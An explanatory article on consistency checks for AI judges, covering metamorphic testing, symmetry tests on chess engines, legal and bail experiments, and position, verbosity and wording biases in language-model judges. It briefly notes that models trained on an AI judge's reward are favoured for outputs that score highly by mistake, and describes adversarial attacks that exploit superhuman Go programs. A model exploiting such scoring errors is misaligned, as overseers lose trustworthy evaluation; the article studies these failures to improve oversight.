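# Consistency checks for AI judges whose verdicts humans cannot verify

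## What can be tested when nobody knows the right verdict?

A consistency check looks for contradictions among a judge's own verdicts, so it needs no list of right answers. Suppose that in early 2026 a forecaster gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning that summer's football World Cup and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage, the opening round. A team must survive the group stage to win the tournament, so surviving must be at least as likely as winning. At least one of the forecasts was therefore wrong, and anyone could see this before the tournament began, even without knowing which one to correct. This example adapts one from *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023).

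The same kind of test applies to an AI judge, a model that scores, ranks or classifies things such as another model's answers, an essay or a legal case. Some AI judges rate one item at a time, while others compare two items or order a whole list, and many also write an explanation (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025, *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*). *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) reports that AI judges assign benchmark scores, select training examples, supply the reward signals that other models learn from, and inform decisions about whether a model is ready for deployment.

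Often nobody can test an AI judge in the obvious way, by comparing its verdicts with the ground truth, because nobody can find out what the correct verdicts are. If a second AI judge checks the first, someone then has to check the second, and so on. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, calls this an infinite monitoring chain.

### Why a verdict may be uncheckable

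A judge may be better at the task than the people who would check it. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, argue that people can no longer reliably write hard questions for the best models and verify the answers. Perhaps no available reader can confirm that an entire 50-page proof is valid, even if they can still check whether a particular step follows from the previous one.

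In other cases, people learn the right verdict only years later, or never. Nobody can score a forecast about 2035 until then, when the model that made it will be long out of use. If a court jails a suspect because a model predicted another crime, nobody will learn what the suspect would have done on release.

Questions of taste and value are different because more skill or time may not settle them. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) explains that open-ended writing often has no single right answer and no rule that a program could apply, so evaluation relies on human preferences or on models trained to reproduce them. Those preferences conflict. Corrada-Emmanuel cites MT-Bench, a benchmark with more than 5,000 human judgments about which of two chatbot answers is better, where the human judges agreed with one another about 80% of the time. Doctors reviewing the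 same medical cases also disagree, so the problem is not limited to taste.

### From related inputs to related verdicts

Fluri and colleagues gave the reasoning in the World Cup example a general form. Let f be the judge, let x₁, …, xₙ be several inputs, and let y₁, …, yₙ be the correct verdicts on them, which nobody knows. P is a relation among inputs and Q is a relation among verdicts. A person must be able to verify both. The check starts from a rule about the correct verdicts:

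P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Q(y₁, …, yₙ)

In words: if the inputs satisfy P, the correct verdicts must satisfy Q. The judge is consistent with respect to this rule if its own verdicts also satisfy Q whenever the inputs satisfy P:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

In the World Cup case, x₁ is the question of whether Argentina will win, and x₂ is the question of whether it will survive the group stage. P is the fact that Argentina cannot win without surviving the group stage. Q is the requirement that the probability given for x₂ be at least as high as the one for x₁. Verdicts of 50% for x₁ and 40% for x₂ are a violation, which is any set of verdicts that breaks Q.

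If the judge's verdicts violate Q, at least one of them is wrong. Were they all correct, each f(xᵢ) would equal yᵢ, and Q would hold. This reasoning doesn't require knowing any yᵢ, so it applies even to a judge that outperforms its examiners. Fluri and colleagues found such violations in a chess engine that plays far better than any person and in a language model making bail decisions.

A violation shows that at least one forecast was wrong, but not which one. Both may have been wrong; for example, the right figures might have been 20% for winning and 90% for surviving. Because the right figure for surviving is at least as high as the right figure for winning, the two errors must add up to at least 10 percentage points, so at least one forecast was off by 5 points or more. Argentina went on to reach the final, where Spain won 1-0, as PBS News reported in *PHOTOS* (2026). That makes the 40%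 look like the worse forecast, although one tournament cannot settle what either probability should have been.

A violation also doesn't show what caused it. In ordinary software, a failed test usually leads the programmer to a faulty line of code, but Terragni (2026) notes in *From Untestable to Testable* that with a language model the cause may lie somewhere among billions of parameters.

Passing a consistency check proves much less than failing one. A forecaster who had given Argentina a 1% chance of winning and a 2% chance of surviving the group stage would have passed the check with two terrible forecasts. Corrada-Emmanuel shows the same asymmetry with two experts who take the same test. If they disagree on any question, they cannot both have a perfect score, but if they agree on every question, both may still be entirely right or entirely wrong. Marro and colleagues reach a similar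 conclusion about searching an answer for flaws. A verified flaw shows that the answer is wrong, while failing to find one shows only that the answer survived that particular search. The value of a pass therefore depends on how many checks the judge faced and how likely those checks were to expose an error.

### An older idea from software testing

Software engineers faced this problem well before anyone used language models as judges. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) considers programs that have no practical "test oracle", a way to tell whether an output is correct. One example is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network of two-way links. In a large network, a tester cannot easily confirm that the reported route is the shortest. But the tester can swap the start and destination and run the program again, and the shortest distance must stay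 the same. The tester can also pick any stop on the reported route and ask for the shortest distances from the start to that stop and from that stop to the destination, which must add up to the original total.

Chen and colleagues were particularly interested in outputs that look right. They describe a faulty program that searches a sorted list of seven numbers and correctly reports the position of 25. The program got this right by luck, which a tester can discover by asking for the neighbouring numbers, 18 and 40. It misses both because a mistake in one line makes it skip part of the list.

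Metamorphic testing is now the standard name for this method. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write its rules in the same form as above, with a relation among inputs implying a relation among outputs. The method's main attraction is that a tester can write a rule once and apply it to any number of unlabelled inputs. Fluri and colleagues present their framework as an instance of metamorphic testing and extend it to cases where the ground truth is beyond human knowledge, not just expensive to collect.

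### Hard and soft checks

The proof above holds only if the rule has no exceptions. A hard check tests a relation that correct verdicts always satisfy. For example, anyone who wins a tournament must have survived its first round. A soft check tests a relation that correct verdicts usually satisfy. Two wordings of a legal case should normally get the same verdict, but rewording a case can change its meaning and so may change the correct verdict.

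Fluri and colleagues mainly used hard checks, which favour soundness (every violation is a real error) over completeness (the checks find every error). Looser rules can expose more errors but also produce false alarms that somebody has to sort out.

Cho and colleagues collected 191 rules from earlier research, implemented 36, and ran about 560,000 tests on three language models. The models broke the rules in 18% of tests on average. When the researchers examined 937 violations by hand, only about 62% were real errors, according to Terragni's account of the work. Some of the false alarms occurred because the change to the input had altered its meaning. In others, the two outputs differed but were both acceptable, or the software that compared them misjudged whether they meant the same thing. The models are now old, but there is little reason to expect better ones to remove these false alarms,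 which come mostly from the ambiguity of language. The rules also missed some faults, since human labels exposed more where they were available.

A rule that is sound for one AI judge may be wrong for another. Ludwick and Hsiao point out that formatting may be irrelevant to whether a summary is faithful to its source but relevant to whether it is professional. Extra detail should lower a score for concision and may raise a score for coverage. Before counting a violation, they ask whether the rule suits the judge's criterion, whether the altered text contains the intended change, and whether the rule applies to that particular pair of texts. If any answer is no, the apparent violation is not evidence against the judge.

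### Reliability and validity

The distinction between reliability and validity in measurement theory helps explain what consistency checks can detect. Reliability is how consistent a judge's verdicts are across repeated measurements. Validity is how well the verdicts measure the quality they are supposed to measure. Chehbouni and colleagues connect reliability with random error and validity with systematic error.

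A bathroom scale illustrates the difference between reliability and validity. If it shows 68, 73 and 70 kilograms for the same person within a minute, it is unreliable. If it shows 73 every time for a person who weighs 70, it is reliable but not valid. An AI judge can likewise score consistently and still be wrong about quality. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) bases its evaluation method on this distinction.

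Repeated weighing will never reveal that a scale adds three kilograms to every reading, but comparing related measurements can. Suppose a person weighs 70 kilograms and a suitcase weighs 10. The scale shows 73 for the person, 13 for the suitcase and 83 for the two together. Since 73 and 13 make 86, the readings are inconsistent, which reveals a systematic error without the need for a standard weight. But a scale that reads 5% too high shows 73.5, 10.5 and 84, which add up. Consistency checks can therefore detect some failures of validity as well as reliability, but they miss any systematic error that preserves the relation being tested.

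*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) sets out a two-phase procedure for testing judges. The first phase needs no human verdicts. It measures how steady a judge remains when the wording of its instructions varies, and what share of the variation in its scores reflects real differences in quality rather than measurement error. A share above 70% counts as acceptable. The second phase compares the judge with human judgment, but only if it passed the first.

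### Three families of check

Most checks on AI judges fall into three families, each with its own version of P and Q.

| Family | P: how the inputs relate | Q: how correct verdicts relate | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance | They differ only in an irrelevant feature | They are the same | Essay A beats essay B when A comes first and loses when A comes second |
| Transitivity | They are the three possible pairings of A, B and C | If A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C | A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A |
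| Coherence | They are different questions whose answers constrain one another | They respect that constraint | A 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage |

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) defined measures for all three in *Aligning with Logic*. Their invariance test swaps the order of two items. Their transitivity test looks for cycles, such as the one in the table. Their coherence test is a simple one that reverses the question, for instance from which item is better to which is worse, and checks whether the answer reverses too.

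Sensitivity is the counterpart of invariance. The verdict should change when a relevant feature of the input changes. In an example for a judge of toxic language, Ludwick and Hsiao took a bland report about a neighbourhood programme and added a passage that compared a residents' association to a daycare room and recommended that any material for the association come in large print, with pictures. The new toxicity score must not be lower than the old one, apart from a small allowance for noise. This rule is cautious, because a judge that missed the insult and repeated its first score would pass.

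The families differ in how often they yield hard checks. Swapping the order of two essays gives a hard check, because it does not change the essays and so should not change a verdict about their quality. Rewording gives a soft check, for the reasons above. Coherence checks are hard where logic or probability connects the questions. They are softer where a principle connects them, such as treating similar cases alike, because people can disagree about which cases are similar.

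### The assumption that a correct verdict exists

Fluri and colleagues' framework depends on a ground truth that is "unknown (but it exists)". An inconsistency proves that at least one verdict is wrong only if there is a correct verdict for it to differ from. The assumption that a correct verdict exists is easy to accept for a chess position or a football tournament, but people dispute it for matters of taste. A judge might prefer the first of three poems to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. If the poems have no correct ranking, nobody can infer from this cycle that any of the three preferences is mistaken. To call the cycle a fault, a critic would need a separate argument that good taste must be consistent.

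## Do the checks find errors in judges that outperform people?

Every chess position has a correct verdict, which is the result of perfect play from both sides (a win for White, a win for Black or a draw), but nobody knows that verdict except in simple endgames. Chess engines, the programs that play and analyse the game, are also far better at it than any person, so even a grandmaster cannot reliably check an engine's verdict on a position. Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, is stronger than any human even on old hardware, and its successor, Stockfish 19, wins more than three times as many pairs of games against it as it loses.

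In 2023 Fluri and colleagues ran consistency checks on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine with superhuman strength. Leela scores a position by exploring possible continuations, and the researchers let it examine 400 positions, or nodes, for each verdict. The score q is the probability that the player to move will win minus the probability that they will lose, so it ranges from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), and a certain draw scores 0. Since the probabilities of a win, a loss and a draw add up to 1, the probability of winning is (q + 1 − d)/2, where d is the probability of a draw. If d stays the same, a change of 0.5 in q changes the probability of winning by 25 percentage points.

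### Four changes that should not matter

If a chess position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the position's value. Pawns move in only one direction, and castling requires the king and a rook to be on their original squares, but every other move works the same way on a rotated or reflected board. The researchers generated 200,000 such positions, with the same four pieces on each side. They applied seven rotations and reflections to each board and recorded the largest difference in score.

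The other three checks used 400,000 positions from the middle of games between masters. One check swaps White's and Black's arrangements of pieces and passes the turn to the other colour, so the player to move faces the same problem as before.

Another consistency check uses forced moves, where a player has only one legal move, for example when a king in check has a single square to escape to. Playing a forced move cannot change either player's prospects. Leela scores each position from the viewpoint of the player whose turn it is, so the scores before and after the move should be equal in size and opposite in sign.

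The last check plays the move that Leela recommends. A score estimates the result if both sides play their best moves, so playing the best move should not change the score. Each move slightly reduces uncertainty, which can shift the score a little, so the researchers ignored discrepancies that small. A large change means that Leela scored one of the two positions wrongly or recommended a bad move.

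### Rare errors, some of them huge

Leela passed most of the time. The table shows how often two scores that should have matched differed by more than a given amount.

| Check | Positions | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 | More than 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
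| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Swapped players | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

Small discrepancies were common, but discrepancies of more than 0.5 appeared on only about 180 of the 200,000 rotated or reflected boards. Each of those boards had seven chances to fail, which makes their failure rates look worse than the others. Swapping the players, which works on any position, almost never exposed a large error.

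One of the large errors came from a master's game. With Black to move, Leela recommended moving a rook to the square e8 and put Black's winning chance at 68%. Leela takes the score of its best move as the score of the whole position, so the 68% was an estimate of Black's chances after the rook move. When the researchers played that move and asked for a new verdict, Leela put Black's winning chance at 0%, because the move gives White an opportunity for checkmate. Most violations don't reveal which verdict is wrong, but here a chess player can follow the mate on the board and see that the 68% was the mistake.

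### More search, fewer violations

An engine gets stronger when it examines more positions before giving a verdict. Fluri and colleagues repeated the recommended-move check with different amounts of search. The share of positions showing a jump of more than 0.25 fell from 11.2% with a single node to 0.2% with 400 nodes and 0.03% with 3,200.

The later gains came slowly. Increasing search eightfold, from 400 to 3,200 nodes, cut violations by a factor of 3 at the smallest threshold and about 6.6 at the 0.25 threshold. On average, each doubling of search removed between 31% and 47% of the remaining violations. The researchers found that the decline was close to a straight line on a log-log plot. If the slower of these trends continued, cutting violations a hundredfold would take about 6,000 times as much search.

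Engines of similar playing strength can also differ in consistency. The researchers ran two versions of Stockfish 15.1, one that evaluates positions with a neural network and an older one that uses rules written by chess experts. They adjusted the amount of search until each version was about as strong as Leela over at least 1,000 games, which took about 81,000 nodes for the neural version and 4.1 million for the older one. At these settings, the neural version's evaluation changed by more than 0.25 on 3.6% of rotated or reflected boards, against 1.2% for the older version. When the researchers cut the older version's search to 81,000 nodes, its rate rose to 12.4%. Its consistency had apparently come from the extra search, and game results alone would not have revealed the difference between the two versions.

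### What a clean random test can prove

All the positions so far were sampled at random. Fluri and colleagues also searched deliberately for positions that Leela scored inconsistently, using a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates by selection and random change. The algorithm started with 1,000 random boards without pawns and measured how much Leela's score for each one changed when the board was rotated 180 degrees. It kept boards with large changes, swapped pieces between pairs of them, made small random alterations and measured again, for up to 20 generations. It then started over, and repeated this process until it had examined 50,000 boards.

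With Leela searching 1,600 nodes, random sampling found discrepancies above 0.75 on 0.01% of 50,000 boards, or about five. The genetic algorithm found them on 0.09% of boards, and on 0.2% and 0.08% in two repeat runs. Random sampling found discrepancies above 0.05 more often, on 15% of boards against about 9% for the genetic algorithm. The genetic algorithm was therefore better only at finding large errors, which matter most to a tester.

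One of the genetic runs found a jump above 1.0, but random sampling found none. Random sampling can miss rare failures. If a judge fails on a share p of inputs, the chance that n random inputs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once p exceeds roughly 3/n. Fifty thousand passes therefore make a failure rate above 0.006% unlikely, but an essay judge with that failure rate could get 60 essays in a million badly wrong.

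Even this guarantee covers only inputs like those in the sample, so it offers little assurance when someone is searching for exceptions. Using an AI judge to supply the reward signal for another model creates the same problem, because training favours the outputs that score highest, including any that score highly by mistake.

Attacks on Go programs show how persistent such exceptions can be. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program built only to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program. It set up a ring-shaped group of stones that KataGo failed to protect, and it could win even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. One of the researchers learned the method and beat several superhuman programs by hand. KataGo's developer then added positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker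 still won 56% of its games against the updated program at 65,536 positions per move. These attacks are not consistency checks, because the lost game exposes the error. But they show that a system can have a weakness that ordinary play rarely reveals and that more search or training on known failures may not remove.

Chess engines have improved a great deal since 2023, but people can still deliberately generate positions that are difficult for them. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs of the desired kind, to create positions where Stockfish often needs a long search to find the best line. Needing a long search is not an inconsistency, but positions like these would be a sensible place to look for consistency violations.

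### Bug or feature?

There is a serious objection to treating these results as evidence of faulty engines. *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, 2025) repeated some earlier symmetry tests of Stockfish 15. The original tests let the engine look only ten half-moves ahead and used many random or artificial positions. The violations reappeared under the same conditions. When the researchers swapped the players, about 10% of the paired verdicts differed by more than 100 centipawns, the value of one pawn.

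They then took 21,000 positions from real games and doubled the search depth to 20 half-moves. Reflecting these boards almost never changed the evaluation by more than 30 centipawns. In a separate sample of 200 realistic positions, every violation disappeared once the search was deep enough. On the original collection of positions, though, going from 10 to 20 half-moves made violations of the player-swap check more frequent.

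The result can change with search depth, as a position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games shows. At a depth of 20, Stockfish 15 gave White a slight advantage of 0.66 pawns. After the researchers swapped the players, it gave Black a decisive advantage of 2.17 pawns. At depths of 25 and above, the two verdicts were close enough to pass the check.

Martin and colleagues traced many of the violations to the order in which Stockfish considers legal moves. Reflecting a board changes that order, and the order affects which lines the engine explores. At a depth of 10, making Stockfish use the same order for both versions of a position eliminated about 95% of the differences on random positions and about two-thirds of those on positions from real games. At a depth of 20, the change eliminated far fewer differences, although it made about half of them negligible. The researchers concluded that the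 behaviour was "a feature, not a bug", because enforcing a consistent order would slow the engine down without making it play better.

The replication's finding is compatible with the logic of a hard check, since at least one of Stockfish's two values is still wrong, whatever the reason. But it casts doubt on whether the error points to a fault that a programmer should repair. A developer who cares about winning games may reasonably ignore the error, while someone who has to act on a single verdict at a fixed depth still gets a number that depends on the board's orientation. The replication also gives good reason to distrust a violation rate measured on artificial inputs. Fluri and colleagues found the highest rates of large errors for Leela on generated boards, but the rook blunder came from a real game.

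### Language models at the chessboard

General-purpose language models do much worse on the same kind of test. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to evaluate 500 pawnless positions before and after a 180-degree rotation. Even with a generous tolerance of 300 centipawns between the two scores, no model was consistent on more than 10.6% of the pairs.

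The models declined to evaluate rotated positions 1,367 times, compared with 355 times for the originals, usually saying that the position was illegal. In 818 cases they said that one side had more than one king, although every board had exactly one king of each colour. They were apparently misreading the line of text that describes the board, so a low score on this check reflects reading errors as well as poor chess judgment.

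These models are not superhuman judges of chess, so the experiment is mainly useful for comparing weaker and stronger systems. Hu and colleagues ranked the models by their consistency on four tests, leaving out rotation because too few pairs had usable scores. This ranking matched the models' ranking by accuracy against Stockfish, except that the top two models were swapped. The result is suggestive at best, because there were only six models and five of them ran without extended reasoning, but it agrees with the results from giving Leela more search.

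### Human rights cases and bail decisions

Legal verdicts are harder to check than chess positions, and it is harder to tell whether a machine outperforms people at legal judgment. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that when a court has detained a defendant, researchers can compare an automated decision only with the human judge's, not with what the defendant would have done on release. Fluri and colleagues ran two legal experiments whose designs are still instructive, though the systems they tested are long out of date.

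The first experiment used a small language model that predicts whether a case involves a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. Its predictions matched the known outcome about 82% of the time. Each case was a list of facts. The researchers had GPT-3.5-turbo reword one fact at a time, then checked by hand that the meaning was the same. For instance, "a second-hand car" became "a used automobile". When they chose the fact at random, the prediction changed only in cases where the model had put the probability of a violation close to 50%.

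Then they looked inside the model to find the fact it weighted most heavily, and reworded that one. Predictions of no violation now flipped 50% of the time. Flips in the other direction occurred in only 7% of cases, so the model leaned strongly towards finding violations. As with the chess boards, random testing would have made the judge look much better than targeted testing did. Rewording is a soft check, however, because it can subtly change a fact's meaning, and such a change matters most in the fact that carries the most weight. This may have contributed to some of the flips, despite the manual review.

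In the bail experiment, Fluri and colleagues described 1,560 real suspects to GPT-3.5-turbo by sex, age, current charge and criminal record, and asked it whether to release each one. They then made ten altered versions of each description, five with a better record or a lesser charge and five with a worse record or a more serious charge. A worse record should never help a suspect get bail. The researchers asked about bail rather than the risk of reoffending because an extra conviction could conceivably lower that risk in some cases, but rewarding a suspect for it would still be unfair.

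For 78 suspects, or 5%, at least one alteration moved the decision in the wrong direction. The main text describes all 78 as denials of bail that changed when the record got worse, but the detailed results show that most of the shifts were to or from "undecided". The model switched from denying bail to granting it for a worse record three times, and from granting it to denying it for a better record seven times. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, reduced the total from 78 to 21. The researchers attributed the low rate to the simplicity of the descriptions. With so few facts to consider, a model can apply a crude rule consistently even if the rule is bad.

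In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) used the simplest consistency check, which is to ask the same question again. They wrote 500 questions about who should win a real dispute, each including the facts and both parties' arguments. Even with the temperature at zero, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 sometimes gave different answers to the same question, naming one party and then the other.

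Other researchers test judges by changing the facts of a case. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) replaces legally irrelevant details in real court documents, such as a party's gender, and submits each version separately so that the model cannot compare them. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) includes both changes that should affect which statutes apply and changes that should not. A judge that refuses everybody bail could pass the bail check, but it would fail a test that requires the verdict to change.

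Repeating the question has become a weak test for some recent systems, because they seldom change their answers. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested several models on 30 questions about legal documents, asking each question 12 times. Jev and Astra each gave the same answer all 12 times on 28 of the questions. Five of Jev's 28 consistent answers were wrong, as were six of Astra's.

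## Does the verdict survive a change of wording or order?

Asking the same question again is one of four simple tests of invariance. Suppose an AI judge has to say which of two answers, X or Y, is better. A tester who has no idea which is better can still run all four:

1. Ask again. The tester sends exactly the same text in a new session and checks whether the judge picks the same answer. Test-retest reliability is how far the verdicts agree across such repeats.
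2. Swap the order. The tester shows X first, then starts afresh with Y first. The position flip rate is the share of pairs on which the judge's preferred answer changes. Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of its place. A common measure is how far the first answer's share of wins, counted over both orders, lies from one half. If the first answer wins 60% of the time, position bias is 0.1.
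3. Reword the question. The tester asks which answer is more helpful, then which one helps the user more, and leaves X and Y untouched.
4. Change the length or format. The tester pads X with repetition, or turns its paragraphs into bullet points, without adding or removing any content. Verbosity bias is a tendency to prefer longer answers whatever they contain.

A judge can pass some of these tests and fail others, as three imaginary judges show:

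| Judge | Same verdict when asked again | Position flip rate | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first answer | 100% | 100% | 0.5 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Always picks the longer answer | 100% | 0% | 0 |

The first judge always gives the same verdict when a comparison is repeated, but swapping the order of the answers reverses every verdict. The coin-tosser has no position bias because it picks the first answer as often as the second. The third judge passes both the repeat and swap tests, and only changing the length of the answers would reveal its flaw.

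### Asking again

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each compare two answers to 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the judge's majority verdict on that question. Each judge gave the same verdict all 50 times on about a third of the questions, but on eight of the 29, more than a fifth of its verdicts went against the majority. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, so verdicts on easier comparisons would probably be steadier. The order of the answers also varied at random between runs, so position bias may explain some of the changes.

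Repeatability depends on how people run a judge as well as on the model. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, sent five models identical prompts five times and measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance, so κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. κ was 0.89 with the temperature close to zero and 0.39 at a temperature of 0.7.

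The software used to run the judge can also affect its consistency. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate how coherent summaries were. The model repeated its rating 99.8% of the time when they queried it directly, but only 68.4% of the time when they sent the same summaries in batches of fifty through an agent program.

### Swapping the order

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) audited 21 AI judges from nine providers, using about 541,000 judgments. The comparisons came from the benchmarks MT-Bench, JudgeBench (where one answer is objectively correct) and RewardBench. The researchers measured position bias for all 21 judges on MT-Bench's 2,391 comparisons. For 17 judges, they also repeated each MT-Bench and JudgeBench comparison three to five times, in both orders, with the temperature at zero and response caching off.

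Position bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.125, so models from the same company could differ greatly. The table shows five of the judges on MT-Bench. Test-retest reliability here is corrected for chance agreement, similar to kappa.

| Judge | Test-retest reliability | Position flip rate | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 0.192 |
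| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 0.125 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 0.004 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.888 | 18.1% | 0.020 |

Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the two highest scores for repeatability and the two highest for position bias. Norman and colleagues call this combination (repeatability above 0.95 with position bias above 0.10) the consistency–bias paradox. A repeat test keeps the order fixed, so a judge that always prefers one position will repeat its verdict every time, which makes the combination less paradoxical than it sounds.

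By contrast, Minimax M2.7's position bias looks negligible, but swapping the order of the answers changed its verdict on almost a fifth of the pairs. Like the coin-tosser's, its flips went in both directions and largely cancelled out, so they barely show up in the average bias.

The position bias figures need some caution. If a judge never declares a tie, its position bias can be at most half its flip rate, because a verdict that stays the same in both orders gives each position one win. Qwen 3 8B's bias of 0.192 is about double that limit. The excess may come from ties, which MT-Bench allows, or from a difference in how the two figures were calculated. The flip rate of 18.9% alongside near-perfect repeatability is enough to establish the main finding without the bias figures.

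Harder questions generally made judges more sensitive to order. The average flip rate rose from 9.9% on MT-Bench to 17.3% on JudgeBench, where GPT-4o-mini reached 38%. But the flip rates of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to about 2% on JudgeBench. All these results come from models available in spring 2026, tested with one set of instructions and with built-in reasoning off or minimal, so they may not apply to newer judges that reason at length.

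The same model can favour the first answer on one task and the second on another. In Yagubyan's experiment, GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. *BayesJudge* (2026) compared summaries in both orders and found the opposite bias. Order affected GPT-4o-mini's verdict on 329 pairs, and on 273 of them the model chose whichever summary came second. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on 794 of 908 such pairs and chose whichever came first on only one. A tester therefore cannot measure a judge's position bias on one task and use it to correct the judge's verdicts on another.

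A flip is also weaker evidence of error when the two answers are equally good and the judge has to name a winner, because there is no correct winner. The swap test is therefore a hard check only if the judge may declare a tie.

### Changing the length or format

Researchers worried about verbosity bias from the start, because an AI judge that rewards length encourages other models to pad their answers. Norman and colleagues measured it as the correlation between the judge's verdict and the difference in length between two answers. All 21 judges scored below 0.011. They contrast this with research from around 2023 that attributed 20–40% of the variance in verdicts to such effects, and conclude that verbosity bias is now a much smaller practical concern.

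That conclusion may be too optimistic. The older figures are shares of variance, so they can't be compared directly with a correlation. A result so close to zero is also surprising on MT-Bench. Bellibatlu and colleagues report that the benchmark's human voters chose the longer answer in roughly 70% of usable comparisons. Norman and colleagues' judges agreed with the human votes 79% to 85% of the time, excluding ties, so one would expect them to share some of that preference.

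A correlation also cannot show whether the judge prefers length itself or the useful detail that longer answers often contain. The padding test changes the length and keeps the content, so it can distinguish the two, but only if length and format are irrelevant to the judge's criterion.

### Rewording the question

Two instructions that ask for the same thing should produce the same verdict on the same work. But a judge's verdict can also vary when the wording stays the same, so the effect of wording must be separated from this ordinary noise. Bellibatlu and colleagues did so by asking each question twice with one wording and twice with another. In one pair of instructions, the first asked whether a statement was "factually correct" and the second whether it was "accurate". They measured sensitivity as the rate of agreement between the two wordings minus the judge's rate of agreement with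 itself when the same wording was repeated.

In a test of 25 judges on 880 items, rewording reduced agreement by 18.1 percentage points for ratings of coherence, 5.7 for factual accuracy, 4.5 for choosing the preferred answer and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant passage. The researchers treated a loss of less than 2 points as unimportant in practice. Once they allowed for similarities among models from the same company, only the losses for coherence and factual accuracy were clearly larger than 2 points.

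The five-point scale explains much of the result for coherence, because it allows more ways to disagree than a yes-or-no question. Many of the scores that changed moved by only one step. Merging the scores into "high" and "low" reduced the loss from 18.1 points to 7.4.

Subtracting noise can also make an unstable judge look robust. One version of DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same coherence rating 63.0% of the time when asked again in the same words and 62.8% of the time when asked in different words. The difference is almost zero only because the judge was already so inconsistent when the wording stayed the same. The researchers therefore drew no conclusions from cases with repeat agreement below 90%.

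Subasic and colleagues found a larger effect. They had Claude 3 Opus paraphrase each judge's original instructions four times, and tested five models on 12 datasets. Kappa was 0.89 for identical prompts. Across the five wordings, it fell to 0.24 in their headline figure, or to 0.40 on average across the tasks they list separately. They also gave the reworded instructions to ten human annotators, whose kappa was 0.80. Earlier research had found that rewording guidelines lowered agreement among people by only about 0.1.

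The choice of wording could change which model ranked first. Subasic and colleagues had a judge rank four models on factual questions under each of the five wordings. Switching from one wording to another changed 43% of the models' positions, though it changed no positions on one dialogue task. Each ranking used only 100 answers, so some of the changes may have involved models of nearly equal quality.

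The five versions may not have asked for the same thing, since annotators who compared them in pairs rated their equivalence at 76 out of 100 on average. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* treats a thorough rewrite as a new measuring instrument that needs its own test. On that view, the experiment compared five different judges and found that they disagreed. That doesn't help someone who has to choose one wording and has no reason to prefer it to the other four.

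A judge can also give stable verdicts under rewording simply by ignoring its instructions. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that when researchers reversed the meaning of a scoring criterion, the judge reversed its verdict in at most 32% of cases.

### Rewording the work being judged

Rewording an essay, a legal case or a poem can justify a different verdict, because the wording may be part of what the judge has to assess. A clumsy paraphrase makes an essay worse, and a poem's wording is part of its value. Rewording is most useful as a consistency check where only the facts should count, though even there it is hard to avoid changing them.

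Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, rewrote moral dilemmas, medical emergencies, legal cases and conflicts between personal obligations while trying to preserve the facts. Three small language models then had to choose between two options. On average, 28.6% of decisions changed. An ordinary paraphrase also changed many decisions, so the more informative figure is the difference between the two:

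| How the researchers rewrote the case | Decisions that changed | Changed after an ordinary paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasised particular values | 36–47% | 18–22% |
| Emphasised short-term or long-term consequences | 23–38% | 16–23% |
| Used more vivid language | 9–17% | 11–19% |

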